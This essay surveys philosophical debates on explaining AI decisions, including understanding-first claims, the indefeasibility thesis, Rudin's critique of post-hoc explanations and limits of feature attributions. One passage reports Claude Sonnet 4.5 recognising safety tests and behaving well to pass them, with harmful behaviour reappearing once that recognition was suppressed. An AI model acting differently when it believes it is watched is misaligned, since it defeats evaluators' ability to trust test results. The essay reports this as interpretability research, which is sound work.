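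The example supports the argument about prediction better than it supports the understanding-first claim. "CLIP called this a phone because of the label" correctly answers one question about the decision, and anyone can check it by peeling off the label. The neurons explain why labels have this effect. Someone who only wants to know what went wrong with this apple may not need that second explanation, but an airport that wanted to use a similar network to scan for weapons would need it, or at least many tests with labels.

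Kästner and Crook's longest case study concerns InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues investigated it in a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. They were looking for circuits, groups of connected neurons that together perform some function, and one of the circuits they found detects curves. It spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The investigation went through several stages:

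- For each neuron in the early layers, the researchers generated an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as neurons for lines, colour contrasts or curves.
- They started from the curve neurons and followed the connections back towards the input, to see which earlier neurons contributed. They found that neurons for simple edges feed into neurons for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve neurons.
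- They showed the curve neurons ordinary photographs, to check that they responded to real curves as well as to artificial ones.
- They considered the possibility that the neurons had only learned a list of particular curved objects. To rule this out, they drew synthetic curves with different colours and fills. The neurons in question responded regardless of colour and fill.
- One of them set the weights of a new network by hand, using the structure they believed they had found. It responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

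The handmade network is the most convincing of these checks, because it would probably have failed if the researchers had misunderstood the circuit. They could also describe what the 50,000 parameters do in a few English sentences, so a large number of parameters doesn't always mean there is a lot to understand.

But the study does not explain any of InceptionV1's decisions. It covers the first five layers, and detecting curves is one early step towards labelling a photograph "boat". To explain that label in the same way, the researchers would have had to follow the computation through all the later layers. If explanation requires this kind of understanding, even the people who produced one of its best examples could not yet explain any of the model's classifications.

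Kästner and Crook don't go that far. They accept that some existing methods are enough to explain particular instances of a system's behaviour, and they want mechanistic research to complement those methods, not replace them. They also assume that information can serve as an explanation if it makes a system less opaque to someone, given that person's interests. The clerk's letter passes this test. So they reject the strict claim that someone must understand the model before a single decision can be explained, but they defend something like it for explaining how a whole system works and whether it is safe.

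They do give one reason why the applicant might care whether an engineer understands the network. Laypeople's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. If no one does, the applicant may be wrong to trust the lender's network, however clear the letter is.

### Can it be done, and is it worth it?

Kästner and Crook answer six objections:

- **Large models are too complex.** GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. They reply that researchers look for patterns and not for the role of each parameter, that patterns recur throughout a network, and that programs can do some of the work. A fairly abstract description may also be enough for some purposes.
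- **People may lack the concepts to describe what networks do.** Scientists often invent or borrow concepts when they need them. Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of a recurring "motif" from systems biology.
- **Biologists don't understand the brain either.** Researchers know every weight in a network, can run any experiment on it, and can build networks that are easier to study.
- **Networks don't divide into parts with separate functions.** The parts need not be single neurons or layers. How far a given network can be divided is an empirical question, and researchers can only answer it by trying.
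- **Companies release models faster than anyone can study them.** Findings about one model may carry over to similar ones. If the research is slow, requiring it before risky uses would also give politicians time to react.
- **A mechanism doesn't tell people what a system will do in society.** They concede that no one could predict all its effects, but think that knowledge of the mechanism would still lead to better predictions than the separate methods do.

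The replies about complexity and division into parts depend on future results, as Kästner and Crook more or less admit. These replies show that the programme was worth attempting in 2024, but not that it would succeed with large language models.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

One objection to requiring understanding comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. They had good evidence that these drugs helped, which mattered more to patients than knowing how they worked would have.

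Theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. For AI, this would suggest that hospitals should test an opaque model on one specific task and use it only for that task, without requiring anyone to understand it. If they choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, they may miss diseases that the opaque model would have found.

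This is mostly an argument about when to use a model, though, not about whether anyone has explained its decisions. A trial can establish that lithium works without explaining how. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still hold that an opaque model's decisions remain unexplained until somebody understands the model, as long as they also accept that hospitals can sometimes do without explanations.

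However, trials do support one modest sort of explanation. If a patient takes aspirin and her pain stops, "because she took aspirin" is a reasonable explanation, and it was reasonable before anyone knew how aspirin works. If the clerk's letter explains nothing because the clerk doesn't know how the network works, then "because she took aspirin" explained nothing back then either. A trial compares groups of patients, so the doctor can't find out what would have happened to this patient without the drug. The clerk is better off in this respect, because the clerk can rerun the network on the same applicant with one entry changed.

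The comparison also shows the limits of testing without understanding. Patients often differ from trial participants, so doctors have to guess how far the results apply to them. In a well-known case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked people with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

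Both sides can cite this case. Those who want models to be understood point out that the researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. Those who rely on testing reply that the mistake would be to use the network for a decision nobody had tested it on. They add that seeing the weight could mislead, since someone might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. They are right about the danger, but people can more easily notice that a model doesn't suit a new task when they have some idea of what it has learned.

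### Reasons without neuroscience

The other challenge is Lipton's point that people explain human decisions without knowing how brains work. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) develop this point into an argument that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard.

Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does: by its physical make-up, by how its parts work together, or by what it believes and wants. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Her beliefs and desires explain this very well, while a list of the states of her neurons would be useless to nearly everyone. Judges and officials also explain their decisions by giving reasons, and nobody asks them how their brains work.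 Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should normally be of this kind too, and that demands to inspect a system's "innards" are misplaced.

They also argue that human decisions are more opaque than people assume. They cite a researcher who thinks that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, based on how much they like an applicant, so a well-dressed person is more likely to get a loan than a dishevelled one. A loan officer who decided this way might still sincerely tell a rejected applicant that the problem was their debts. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a related suggestion by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

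Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes this reasoning, which it divides into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If a loan officer's reasons may be inventions, the applicant has grounds to want better evidence from both the officer and the machine. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and argues that people should hold algorithms to higher standards of transparency than humans in two kinds of situation.

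Kästner and Crook's point about access gives one reason for treating a loan officer and a network differently. Engineers can test each part of a network separately, but nobody can do this with the officer's brain. It makes sense to accept less evidence about the officer if that is all anyone can get.

But the human case is a problem for the understanding-first claim only if people explain each other's decisions without understanding how people work, and it isn't clear that they do. Anyone who hears about Mary's evening already knows that people who want to save tend to avoid expensive evenings, and that a cheap night out might have changed her mind. This is a rough understanding of how circumstances lead people to decisions, although it doesn't mention neurons. If it counts, explanations of human decisions do rest on prior understanding. But Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that it is largely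 an illusion, in which case many human explanations may be worse than they seem, and they make a poor standard for machines.

Either way, this knowledge doesn't automatically carry over to a neural network. "The system was worried about your debts" is easy to understand but would be false of the network that ignores debts. Zerilli and colleagues think people can describe computers at a similar level of abstraction, using the terms of high-level programming languages instead of beliefs and desires. Such a description may well be enough for the applicant, but someone still has to check whether it is true of the network.

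### How much do researchers understand?

Researchers have made progress with large language models since the *Distill* articles, but they are a long way from understanding one completely. A basic difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then try to work out what each feature stands for. By mid-2024, this worked on models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

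At the end of 2025, however, one of the leading groups gave up on complete reverse engineering as its goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team was disappointed with progress towards this goal, both its own and other people's, and that near-complete reverse engineering still felt "far out of reach". The team gave several reasons:

- Superposition remains a problem, especially where a feature is spread across several layers.
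- Sparse autoencoders reproduce the network's activity only approximately, and the error shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did.
- Models now write long chains of text, hold conversations and use tools, which makes the process behind an answer much more complicated than a single pass through the network.
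- Networks that people can inspect directly have improved, but show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the largest models.

The problem of compensating parts weakens one of Kästner and Crook's replies. They were more hopeful about networks than about brains partly because researchers can do any experiment on a network and observe all its effects. Researchers can still do this, but the effects of an experiment on one part don't always reveal what that part was for.

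The team also found sparse autoencoders less useful than it had hoped. It had predicted that classifiers built on their features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has learned facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, simpler methods usually worked better.

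Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his expectations. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarises his view this way: the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the same interview, Nanda praised probes as boring but effective. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to detect some property in a network's internal activity. They can be useful monitors without explaining much. Gambhir and colleagues note that a probe may detect information that the network never uses.

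Barez and colleagues still list complete mechanistic understanding among six current directions of research, and Google DeepMind's team says it can't rule out achieving it with more time and investment. But Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. They warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they treat the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

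If explaining a decision required a complete account of the mechanism, nobody could explain any decision of a large language model today. Researchers seem to have explained some things about these models with much less, which is a reason to doubt the strongest version of the understanding-first claim. Google DeepMind's team gives an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour before releasing it in 2025, the rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a contrasting pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

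The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, yet they could give a plausible explanation of its perfect score. This case better fits a weaker version of the claim, that people need to understand only the parts of a model that their explanation describes. The researchers could show that subtracting the pattern changed the model's behaviour just by running the tests again, but they needed to know what the pattern does to say that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. Google DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty of such work, since the change in behaviour could also be a side effect of tampering with the model.

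## Could explanation come first and interpretation second?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that people can already explain the output of any neural network, however complex. In their view, interpretation comes afterwards, when somebody finds the explanation hard to understand.

Erasmus and colleagues were reacting to a common belief that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate. Some researchers also hold that people need explanations to judge whether a system is trustworthy. Together, these views imply that a system's trustworthiness becomes harder to judge as its accuracy improves. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. They think researchers often say "explainable" when they mean "understandable". They would rather apply the theories of explanation that philosophers of science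 have worked on since the 1940s than invent new ones for AI.

### Four accounts of explanation

The theories they use all divide an explanation into three parts: the thing to explain, the facts that explain it, and a process that connects the two. To see how this works, suppose that the lender's network has only three units:

unit A = 4 × income − 10 × missed payments

unit B = 4 × income

score = A − B + 5

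For the refused applicant, who has an income of $50,000 and one missed payment, A is 10, B is 20 and the score is −5. Income adds the same amount to A and B, so it cancels out. The network therefore in effect follows the earlier rule, 5 − 10 × missed payments. This network is small enough to write out in full, but real networks have far more units, and those units do more than add.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological account of explanation in 1948. On this account, people explain an event by deducing it from true statements that include at least one law. For example, they can deduce that a steel bearing moved from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody moved a magnet close to the bearing. In the loan case, the three equations and the rule that the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0 take the place of laws. The applicant's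 data are the particular facts, and the refusal follows by arithmetic.

Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that laws make probable but not certain. A doctor might explain a patient's breast cancer by citing her mutation in the BRCA1 gene and the higher probability of cancer in people with that mutation. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain a network's accuracy, not why it made a single decision. The training procedure and data make it probable that the network's outputs are correct.

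According to Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account (1984), we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. We do this by tracing processes that carry a structure through space and time, and the interactions in which processes change each other. For example, noise cancellation happens when a sound wave meets its inverted copy. In a network, the operations of each layer count as processes and the signals between units count as interactions, and together they lead to the score.

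New mechanist accounts explain a phenomenon by identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis does. A neural network's entities are its units and layers, its main activity is passing signals, and the mechanism runs from the input data to the decision. The explanation could also include the electrical circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues stop at the units because they see no sign that hardware details affect the network's decisions. Kästner and Crook also look for mechanisms, but they want to know how a network's parts work together, which a diagram of units and weights doesn't show.

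Erasmus and colleagues discuss a real network that rates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. When a hospital tried it out, its ratings matched expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories of density. A deductive explanation of one rating would list every weight, every connection and all the numbers that make up the image. Nobody could follow such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that it would still be an explanation.

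### Can an explanation become too complex to be one?

They call their main claim the indefeasibility thesis. It holds that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. The argument is easiest to see for deductive explanations:

1. Suppose that an outcome follows deductively from a law L and some observations.
2. Replace L with a set of more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, that together entail L.
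3. The outcome still follows deductively, and the detailed laws are still laws.
4. So the longer version is still a deductive explanation of the outcome.

For example, the lender can deduce the refusal from "score = 5 − 10 × missed payments" or from the equations for units A and B. If the network had a million weights, the deduction would be much longer but still a deduction. Similarly, in the other accounts, new statistical facts may change how probable an outcome is, but the reasoning remains inductive, and adding parts to a mechanism doesn't stop it from being a mechanism.

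Erasmus and colleagues accept that this allows many bad explanations. In a standard example, someone explains why salt dissolved and adds an irrelevant claim about hexed salt. They hold that the addition makes the explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation. They also say that the complexity of accurate networks, unlike the hex, isn't irrelevant. But some of that complexity can be irrelevant. The deduction through A and B mentions the applicant's income, which made no difference to the outcome, and such an irrelevant detail would be very hard to notice in a list of a million weights.

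Their thesis also depends on which theories of explanation they include. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya objects that they left out Philip Kitcher's influential theory, on which explaining means giving a unified account of many different phenomena. He argues that their thesis is false on this theory. Erasmus and Brunet reply that networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy supporters of Kitcher's theory too.

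Unlike explanation, understanding depends partly on the person, and adding complexity can make an account impossible for anyone to follow. Erasmus and colleagues agree with several recent philosophers that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it. But they hold that people can explain things they don't understand, as students often do while learning.

### Interpretation as a second step

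An explanation that is too hard to understand can be interpreted. Interpretation is "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable", and it produces another explanation. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation, so here it is a property of explanations, as it is for Markus and colleagues. However, an explanation can be interpretable in this sense before anyone understands it. For example, the page of algebra is interpretable if a debt adviser can turn it into a sentence that the applicant can follow.

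Erasmus and colleagues describe interpretations with three pairs of terms. All three pairs apply to the refusal, starting from the deduction through units A and B.

A partial interpretation keeps the thing to explain but changes how it is explained. For example, the lender could replace the three equations with 5 − 10 × missed payments and deduce the same refusal in one line. A total interpretation changes all three parts of the explanation. Suppose the engineers' explanation uses an input x₂, a weight on x₂ and an output y that is below 0. Replacing "x₂" with "missed payments" and "y is below 0" with "refusal" throughout would change every part.

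The problem is that a total interpretation could end up explaining something else. If the lender explained why its network refuses people with unpaid phone bills, that would help this applicant only if unpaid bills and missed payments were suitably related. So in a total interpretation, the two explanations must be related in a way that lets people understand one through the other.

An explanation is **local** relative to another if it covers only a subset of the same cases. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of any number. The function |x| explains all of its outputs, but for positive numbers it's enough to say that the network returns x. For the lender's network, a simple local explanation is that applicants with no missed payments all score +5 and get the loan. A **global** explanation has to cover everyone else as well. The most local explanation would cover only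 this applicant's refusal, and the lender could give it by picking out the features that most affected that decision.

**Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. One way to measure the difference is to add up the squared errors over all inputs, whereas LIME does this near a single case. Suppose the lender describes its network with a decision tree that asks only whether the applicant has missed any payments, and gives −5 for yes and +5 for no. The tree is correct for the refused applicant, but the network gives −15 to someone with two missed payments. The tree is wrong by 10 points for that person, which adds 100 to the total error.

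The lender could add branches for two missed payments, three missed payments and so on, which would make the tree more accurate but also larger. Erasmus and colleagues describe the same difficulty with real networks. Decision trees can approximate a network as closely as anyone likes, but the trees for useful networks tend to be very large, so people often have to give up some accuracy to get a tree they can read.

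An isomorphic interpretation matches the original in a more familiar form, as 5 − 10 × missed payments matches the three equations. Changing the form can help because someone may understand one version and not the other. But Erasmus and colleagues treat a tree as nearly isomorphic to a network if it reproduces the network's outputs closely enough, so its intermediate steps may not match the network's. The short formula has no unit B, so it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of how the network calculates.

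These terms fit existing methods quite well. LIME, for example, gives local and approximative interpretations. But neither LIME nor the clerk who reruns the network starts from a complex explanation and simplifies it. In both cases someone could write out the full deduction, but nobody has to, so even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, the explanation that comes first may never be written down.

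### Would the full list answer the applicant?

Suppose the lender sends the applicant every weight in its network, their data and the result of each unit's calculation. Whether this explains the refusal depends on what the applicant is asking. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes several questions that people may have about a prediction. In the loan case, they are roughly:

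- Why did I get this decision?
- Why did the lender refuse me instead of approving me?
- Which applicants similar to me would the network approve?
- What information about me did the network use?
- Which model did the lender use?

The list shows the applicant which model the lender used and what data went into it. Räz thinks someone asking for an explanation can reasonably want to know both, even though neither question begins with "why". If the model is simple enough, describing the whole function could even fully answer the open question at the top.

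The questions about approval are harder. The weights determine what the network would do with any applicant, so in principle they contain the answer. But the deduction from this applicant's data to −5 covers only the case that happened. Finding the contrast takes a different calculation, in which the applicant has no missed payments, A and B are both 20, and the score is +5. For a network with a million weights, a computer would do this calculation, as it did when the clerk reran the network. So the rerun tells the applicant why they were refused instead of approved, and the clerk could do it without reading the list.

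Philosophers disagree about whether the clerk's result is an explanation. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) separates "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" from "What change would have led to approval?" He thinks an answer to the second question is a hypothetical statement, not an explanation. Räz is more permissive, arguing that learning which similar cases get a different result tells people something about why the network classified this one as it did.

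Räz also points out that contrasts can leave something out. If the applicant asks which change to their data would have got them the loan, they take the network for granted, but they may have a better complaint about the network itself, for instance that it ignores income. To pursue that complaint, they need to know why the lender chose this model over another, and neither the rerun nor the list of weights can show this.

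It also matters which parts of machine learning an explanation uses. Räz distinguishes five parts: the system in the world that people want to model, the data, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes it, and the training procedure. Any of these may be what someone wants to explain or what they use to explain it. A model's inner workings may therefore be relevant to loan applicants even if, as people sometimes say, applicants don't care about them. An applicant may only want the lender to explain the refusal, but the best explanation may draw on the model or on how the lender trained it.

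Suppose the lender trained its network on past customers who all earned about the same. The network couldn't have learned from them how income affects repayment. An explanation that draws on the training data could include this fact, while one based on reruns could only show that income makes no difference.

Räz denies that a complete record would explain the refusal. Someone could in principle cite the entire history of an output, including the model, the training process and the data, but he writes that this "is not an explanation", because it is too large for anyone to grasp. He thinks explanations must be grounded in facts and that people must be able to grasp them, at least with suitable scientific training or guidance. Meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other, much as with completeness and readability in Gilpin and colleagues' account. He also thinks that showing an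 account fits the deductive-nomological pattern is of little use, because philosophers know of accounts that fit it and explain badly.

### Understanding without explanation

Páez argues that nobody can give a traditional explanation of an opaque model's decision, and researchers should aim for understanding instead. Traditional theories require explanations to be true, so whoever gives one needs access to the causes, laws or probabilities behind the event. He thinks people lack this access for deep networks, even with the training data and all the weights, because they can't trace a network's successes and failures to particular paths through it.

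People can understand things through representations that aren't strictly true, though. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions to make the system easier to understand. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is not strictly true. For opaque models, Páez recommends simple approximations such as decision trees, provided users can follow them and know where they are reliable. The tree with one question about missed payments would be good enough for the refused applicant, but not for an auditor who wanted to check everybody's score.

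Although Páez gives up on explanation, he keeps something close to the understanding-first claim. In his example, a person has heard many times that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand it, because they can't say what would happen if human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Answering such questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding a single decision likewise requires some understanding of the model.

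He therefore thinks little of changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs, because he thinks it leads people to generalise from very weak evidence. This is a fair warning to a clerk who concludes from one rerun that missed payments always decide the outcome. But the clerk's letter makes a claim about only one applicant, and the rerun is enough to support that claim.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), replies directly to Erasmus and colleagues. He argues that the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever actually produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it. It is false if it means that people can always give a true description of what produced the output. He has several objections:

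- Very different sets of weights can make equally accurate networks, so nobody can verify which set produced a given output.
- Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights describes one particular network.
- The fact that a network is usually right gives people a reason to trust its answer, but doesn't explain how it reached that answer.
- The units in a network exchange numbers, not physical signals, so talk of causes and mechanisms is only an analogy.

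The objection about weights applies to outsiders who have only the network's outputs. The lender's engineers can print the weights, so they don't have to infer them from the outputs. They can then give a true description of the calculation, even if nobody can follow it.

The objection about laws is better. The equations for A and B hold for every applicant, but only at this lender and until its engineers retrain the network. They are more like the wiring of a particular machine than a law of magnetism. Páez weakens his case somewhat when he says elsewhere in the chapter that models are "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many possible inputs. Still, if Hempel's standard for laws is the right one, the long deduction doesn't meet it.

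Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI". Like Speith and colleagues, he thinks researchers should test understanding by what people can do with a system. They could then compare methods without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

### What the two orders disagree about

Some of the conflict between Erasmus and colleagues and the understanding-first side is only about terminology. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean understanding how a model works, which they place before explanation. For Erasmus and colleagues, the full list of weights already belongs to an explanation, and interpretation makes that explanation understandable. Both sides would give similar advice to an engineer with an unreadable network, namely to find an account of it that people can follow.

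Erasmus and colleagues hold that nobody can understand a refusal without an explanation of it. The understanding-first claim is that nobody can explain a refusal unless someone understands the network. These two claims can both be true. For example, an engineer could first come to understand the network and then explain the refusal to the applicant, who would understand it as a result.

An engineer could copy out all the weights, do the arithmetic and arrive at −5 without any idea of what the network has learned. Erasmus and colleagues would say that this engineer has explained the refusal, while supporters of the understanding-first claim would say that the engineer has only repeated the calculation. This disagreement has practical consequences. If the calculation is an explanation, every network whose weights somebody has kept is explainable, and a rule that required lenders to use explainable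 models would rule out almost nothing. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, and think that people should demand interpretability instead.

People who separate explanation from understanding can also answer philosophers who think an explanation must suit its audience. The separation lets people use whichever account of explanation fits their purpose and describe exactly what interpretation adds. It also fits the way people talk about difficult proofs, which may be correct explanations before most readers can follow them. But at least a few specialists can usually follow a difficult proof, whereas nobody can follow a list of a million weights. Braverman and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether such a list could be an explanation, because participants' ratings were only mildly negative.

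Which order is right depends on whether something must be understood to count as an explanation. If it must, interpretation has to come first, because the list of weights explains nothing until somebody can make sense of it. If an explanation only has to connect true facts to the outcome in the right way, the list may already be one, and interpretation comes second.

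## Can an opaque model's decisions be explained truthfully from outside?

The clerk who reruns the lender's network explains a decision without knowing how the network works. So does LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". She is thinking of explanations that consist of a second, readable model that reproduces most of the first one's outputs. Her argument is roughly this:

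1. If the readable model matched the opaque one in every case, people could use the readable model and discard the other.
2. So as long as anyone still needs the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.
3. People can't be certain whether the explanation is correct in a given case.
4. So they can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either.

An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether they are among them.

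Rudin concludes that people should use intrinsically interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. She considers a rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

Such a rule would rarely sacrifice much accuracy if interpretable models were usually as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin thinks they are, at least for data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results helped her team find mistakes in the data. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula with more than 130 factors that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.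 On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of a short rule list that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The case is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains.

Designing a model to be interpretable doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out that designers often make only part of a model readable. For example, some language networks calculate "attention" weights, which researchers have used to show how much each word mattered. But earlier layers may have mixed information from several words before the network applies the weights, so a large weight at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there was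 important.

### Does a simpler explanation have to be wrong?

The first step of Rudin's argument allows for perfect explanations. The rule 5 − 10 × missed payments is simpler than the three-unit network described earlier and matches its output for every applicant. Rudin would call that network interpretable and tell the lender to use the rule instead. This is good advice, but the lender can follow it only after somebody has found the rule.

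A more serious problem is that many explanations don't try to reproduce the whole model. "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan" is much simpler than the network because it leaves nearly everything out, which makes it incomplete but not false.

Rudin herself gives an example of a short, true explanation. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Nobody could take in the whole list, but the lender can tell an applicant which condition they met, and that condition is enough for a refusal whatever else is in their file. The example shows that an explanation can be far simpler than the model and still be entirely true. But the lender reads the reason off a model that already consists of rules, so the example doesn't show that an outsider could find such reasons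 for a neural network.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can agree with a model almost everywhere and still use different information. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model that used race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not be linear, and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. She suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions".

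This is a good reason to distrust explanations that only summarise past outputs. But someone who could run COMPAS at will could do better than ProPublica. They could enter the same person twice, changing only the race, or find that the model doesn't take race as an input. Rudin notes that outsiders may not be able to query a secret model. An explanation from outside therefore needs either access to the model or a lender willing to run it.

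### Two rules with the same attribution

Access to the model isn't enough if the method throws away what it learns. Suppose that the lender uses one of these rules, and the applicant doesn't know which:

- **Rule A:** refuse anyone who has missed a payment and has a debt ratio over 25%.
- **Rule B:** refuse anyone who has missed a payment or has a debt ratio over 25%.

The applicant has one missed payment and a debt ratio of 30%, so the lender refuses them under either rule.

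One popular way to explain the refusal is with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of cooperation among the people who cooperated. To apply them to a model, someone starts from a baseline case and changes the features one at a time to the applicant's values. They note how much each change alters the output, and then average over every order in which they could have made the changes. Here the baseline is a person with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 20%. If 1 stands for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the possible combinations give these outputs:

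| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders, since either the missed payment or the debt can come first. The missed payment's share is therefore

½ × (output with the missed payment only − output with neither) + ½ × (output with both − output with the debt only)

Under rule A, the missed payment's contribution is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. Under rule B, it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The same calculation gives the debt ½ under both rules. So the applicant receives the same explanation under either rule, that the missed payment and the debt each contributed half.

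But they need different advice. Under rule A, they would get the loan if they had no missed payment or if they brought their debt down to 25%. Under rule B, they would need both changes. An applicant who reads "half each" might reasonably expect fixing one problem to get them halfway to a loan, which is wrong under both rules.

The attribution is accurate, since each feature's average contribution is ½, but it doesn't tell the applicant what they wanted to know. Outsiders can still distinguish the rules. Anyone who calculates the Shapley values has to run the model on all the combinations in the table, and the outputs differ in the two middle rows, but averaging hides the difference. The clerk can tell the rules apart just by entering the applicant with no missed payments and the debt still at 30%. If the lender approves, it uses rule A.

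### Do attributions work better for real models?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is much more general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, the best-known method that uses Shapley values, meets both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from the baseline to the actual case.

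An example shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose a lender's score adds points for income to separate points for everything else. The income points rise from 0 at $20,000 to 20 at $60,000, then fall by 1 for every further $5,000, so an applicant who earns $70,000 gets 18. If the baseline income is $20,000, any complete and linear method must give income a share of 18 − 0 = 18. At another lender, the income points rise steadily from 0 at $20,000 to 18 at $70,000 and keep rising, so income again gets a share of 18. Earning slightly more would lower the applicant's score at the first lender and raise it at the second, but income's share is the same at both.

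Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any local behaviour and any attribution. Suppose an auditor sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's present income. The auditor can use any decision rule, but the result is always

guaranteed success rate for rising models ≤ 1 − guaranteed success rate for falling models

If the auditor's rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, it is right at most 20% of the time for some falling models. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed could do equally well. The theorem requires the baseline to include cases outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, and the family of possible models to be rich enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. It doesn't apply if the auditor knows the model is linear.

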